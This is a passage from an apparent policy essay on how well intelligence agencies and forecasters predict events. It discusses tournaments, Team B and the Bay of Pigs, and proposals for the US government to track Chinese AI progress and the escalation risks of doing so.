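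These results look much better than the record on Soviet missiles or Iraq, but the study left out about a third of the unit's unconditional forecasts. Some used words too vague to score, such as "could" or "might", and others had unclear outcomes. Scoring each vague forecast as a 50 percent probability made the overall score only slightly worse.

Tetlock and Mellers (2014) suspect in *Judging political judgment* that many of the questions were easy. The analysts got more than half of them almost perfectly right, and 96 percent of the forecasts were for less than a year ahead. The scoring also gave failing to predict a world war no more weight than any other mistake.

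In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes examined 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them. The most prominent judgments were as accurate as the rest. But no government has a record of forecasting runaway AI progress, so the study doesn't show how well analysts would do at it.

### What forecasting tournaments add

*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) reports on a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events over two years. Forecasters tended to be more accurate if they had training in probability, worked in teams that shared their reasoning, or were more intelligent, politically knowledgeable or open-minded. According to Tetlock and Mellers, whose group won the wider competition, the best teams did about as well as the Canadian analysts over similar periods.

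People often say that the best tournament forecasters, known as superforecasters, beat professional intelligence analysts by 30 percent. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* calls this a misconception, because the comparison used the winning project's best method of combining forecasts.

For about ten years, until 2020, American agencies also ran an internal prediction market, in which employees bet points on future events. Researchers took 99 questions from 41 intelligence reports and found that the market's forecasts were more accurate than the forecasts experienced analysts thought the reports implied. But *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a commentary on this work, points out that the analysts' own forecasts were as accurate as the market's.

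The wording of the reports may have contributed to the problem. Readers' interpretations differed by at least 50 percentage points on 22 of the 83 questions that more than one reader judged. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, military planners who put the chance of success at about 30 percent told President Kennedy it was "fair", which he took to mean good.

Some tournaments have covered AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, so a government may benefit from consulting both.

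Forecasters can also misjudge AI companies' motives. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast underestimated progress on one hacking test by 20 percentage points. Many forecasters had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because such scores might bring more scrutiny.

AI could make forecasts quicker to update. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several models had become statistically as accurate as superforecasters on its test. But an agency that used these models to judge AI progress would be relying on products of the companies it was judging.

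Scoring forecasts would help agencies most on questions they can settle soon. For example, analysts could forecast how a Chinese company's next model will do on a hidden test, and learn within months whether they were right. Tetlock and Mellers argue that agencies without records of their accuracy tend to react to a failure by becoming quicker or slower to raise the alarm. That reduces either missed threats or false alarms but increases the other, whereas better methods can reduce both.

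### Team B

In 1976, a presidential advisory board persuaded the CIA to let outsiders challenge its estimates of the Soviet Union. Three panels examined the same secret evidence as the intelligence agencies. The best known, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet intentions and is the one people usually mean by "Team B". The organizers deliberately chose members who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

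The panel accused the agencies of mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders, like American ones, mainly wanted to deter an attack. The criticism was reasonable, because that assumption had contributed to the low missile forecasts of the 1960s.

But the panel replaced it with an equally firm assumption that Soviet leaders sought superiority, and read the evidence accordingly. For example, it found no sign that the Soviets had deployed a new way of detecting submarines that didn't rely on sound. The panel found this hard to understand, given how much they had spent on research, and suggested that they might have deployed one in secret. Analysts later made the same mistake about Iraq.

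Nobody set up a matching panel of people who thought the agencies were too alarmed. An outside review with members from only one side will tend to push an estimate toward that side's view, even if the estimate was already right.

A review of Chinese AI progress would face an added difficulty because many qualified reviewers work for companies with a stake in the answer. The organizers could choose reviewers who disagree and ask each to write down, before seeing the secret evidence, what would change their mind. They could also give more weight to reviewers with a good forecasting record.

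### Proposals for monitoring foreign AI

Fist wants a government team to predict, before foreign models are released, what they will be able to do. It would draw on research papers, code, any available model files, secret intelligence and advice from American developers. He suggests housing the team at the National Institute of Standards and Technology because it can hire flexibly and pay fairly well. The people who build the best models are often in their twenties, and almost all of them work outside government.

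Such a team might have anticipated DeepSeek, whose papers described its main efficiency methods more than seven months before V3. It could also record each prediction and check it when the model came out, which would quickly show whether the team was any good. The team would be much less useful for assessing a company that had stopped publishing.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief recommends that the National Intelligence Council regularly assess which new technologies will matter for American security and competitiveness, and brief Congress and the public every year. For AI, this could include the comparison with American progress that National Intelligence Estimates leave out. But a year is longer than most estimates of the gap between the two countries. Quarterly updates would suit AI better, and each could report the gap by several measures to show readers how much it depends on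 the measure used.

CNAS recommends tracking both the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading models against set thresholds. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), which draws on a meeting of about 80 people in Washington, suggests thresholds such as the ability to automate research or work alone for long periods. These abilities are more useful to track than the vague term AGI, but they are much harder to see from abroad than chips. Analysts who track both might come to rely on chips because they can count them, much as their predecessors relied on uranium ore.

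The Cipher Brief article also recommends letting intelligence officers talk to American companies with less paperwork. In a RAND exercise that Predd and colleagues describe, players received intelligence that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They stressed that the government needed to understand advanced AI at home and abroad.

With freer contact, analysts could estimate an American company's progress using only the kinds of evidence they have about Chinese companies, then compare the estimate with the company's internal records. This would show how large their errors were and which evidence had misled them. Chinese companies may work differently, so doing well on this test would not guarantee an accurate estimate of China's progress.

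The Federation of American Scientists goes further and suggests a single government center for advanced AI, modeled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. The new center could stop warnings from getting lost between offices. But the Department of Energy was right about Iraq's aluminum tubes partly because it had its own experts, so a central office would still need to allow independent experts to disagree.

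### When watching looks like an attack

If a Chinese laboratory finds American hackers in its network, it can't easily tell whether they came to read the training records, steal the model or sabotage it. Satellite photographs are less intrusive, but they also give the exact positions of buildings that missiles could hit.

The American think tank CNAS recommends tracking China's AI progress, but the same list also recommends preparing to steal China's AGI and rehearsing an intervention to stop it. An analyst in Beijing who read that list might reasonably see the tracking as the first step of a plan, which would give China another reason to hide its work.

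The United States could reduce this risk by relying first on open sources, released models and satellites, and by keeping the people who judge Chinese progress separate from those who plan sabotage. But China could not easily check that the two groups were separate.

The United States and China could also agree on which kinds of monitoring to tolerate. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to check the other's compliance with arms control agreements. CNAS notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. A similar promise about satellites would help each country count the other's data centers, but neither would learn how much of the research inside them was done by AI.
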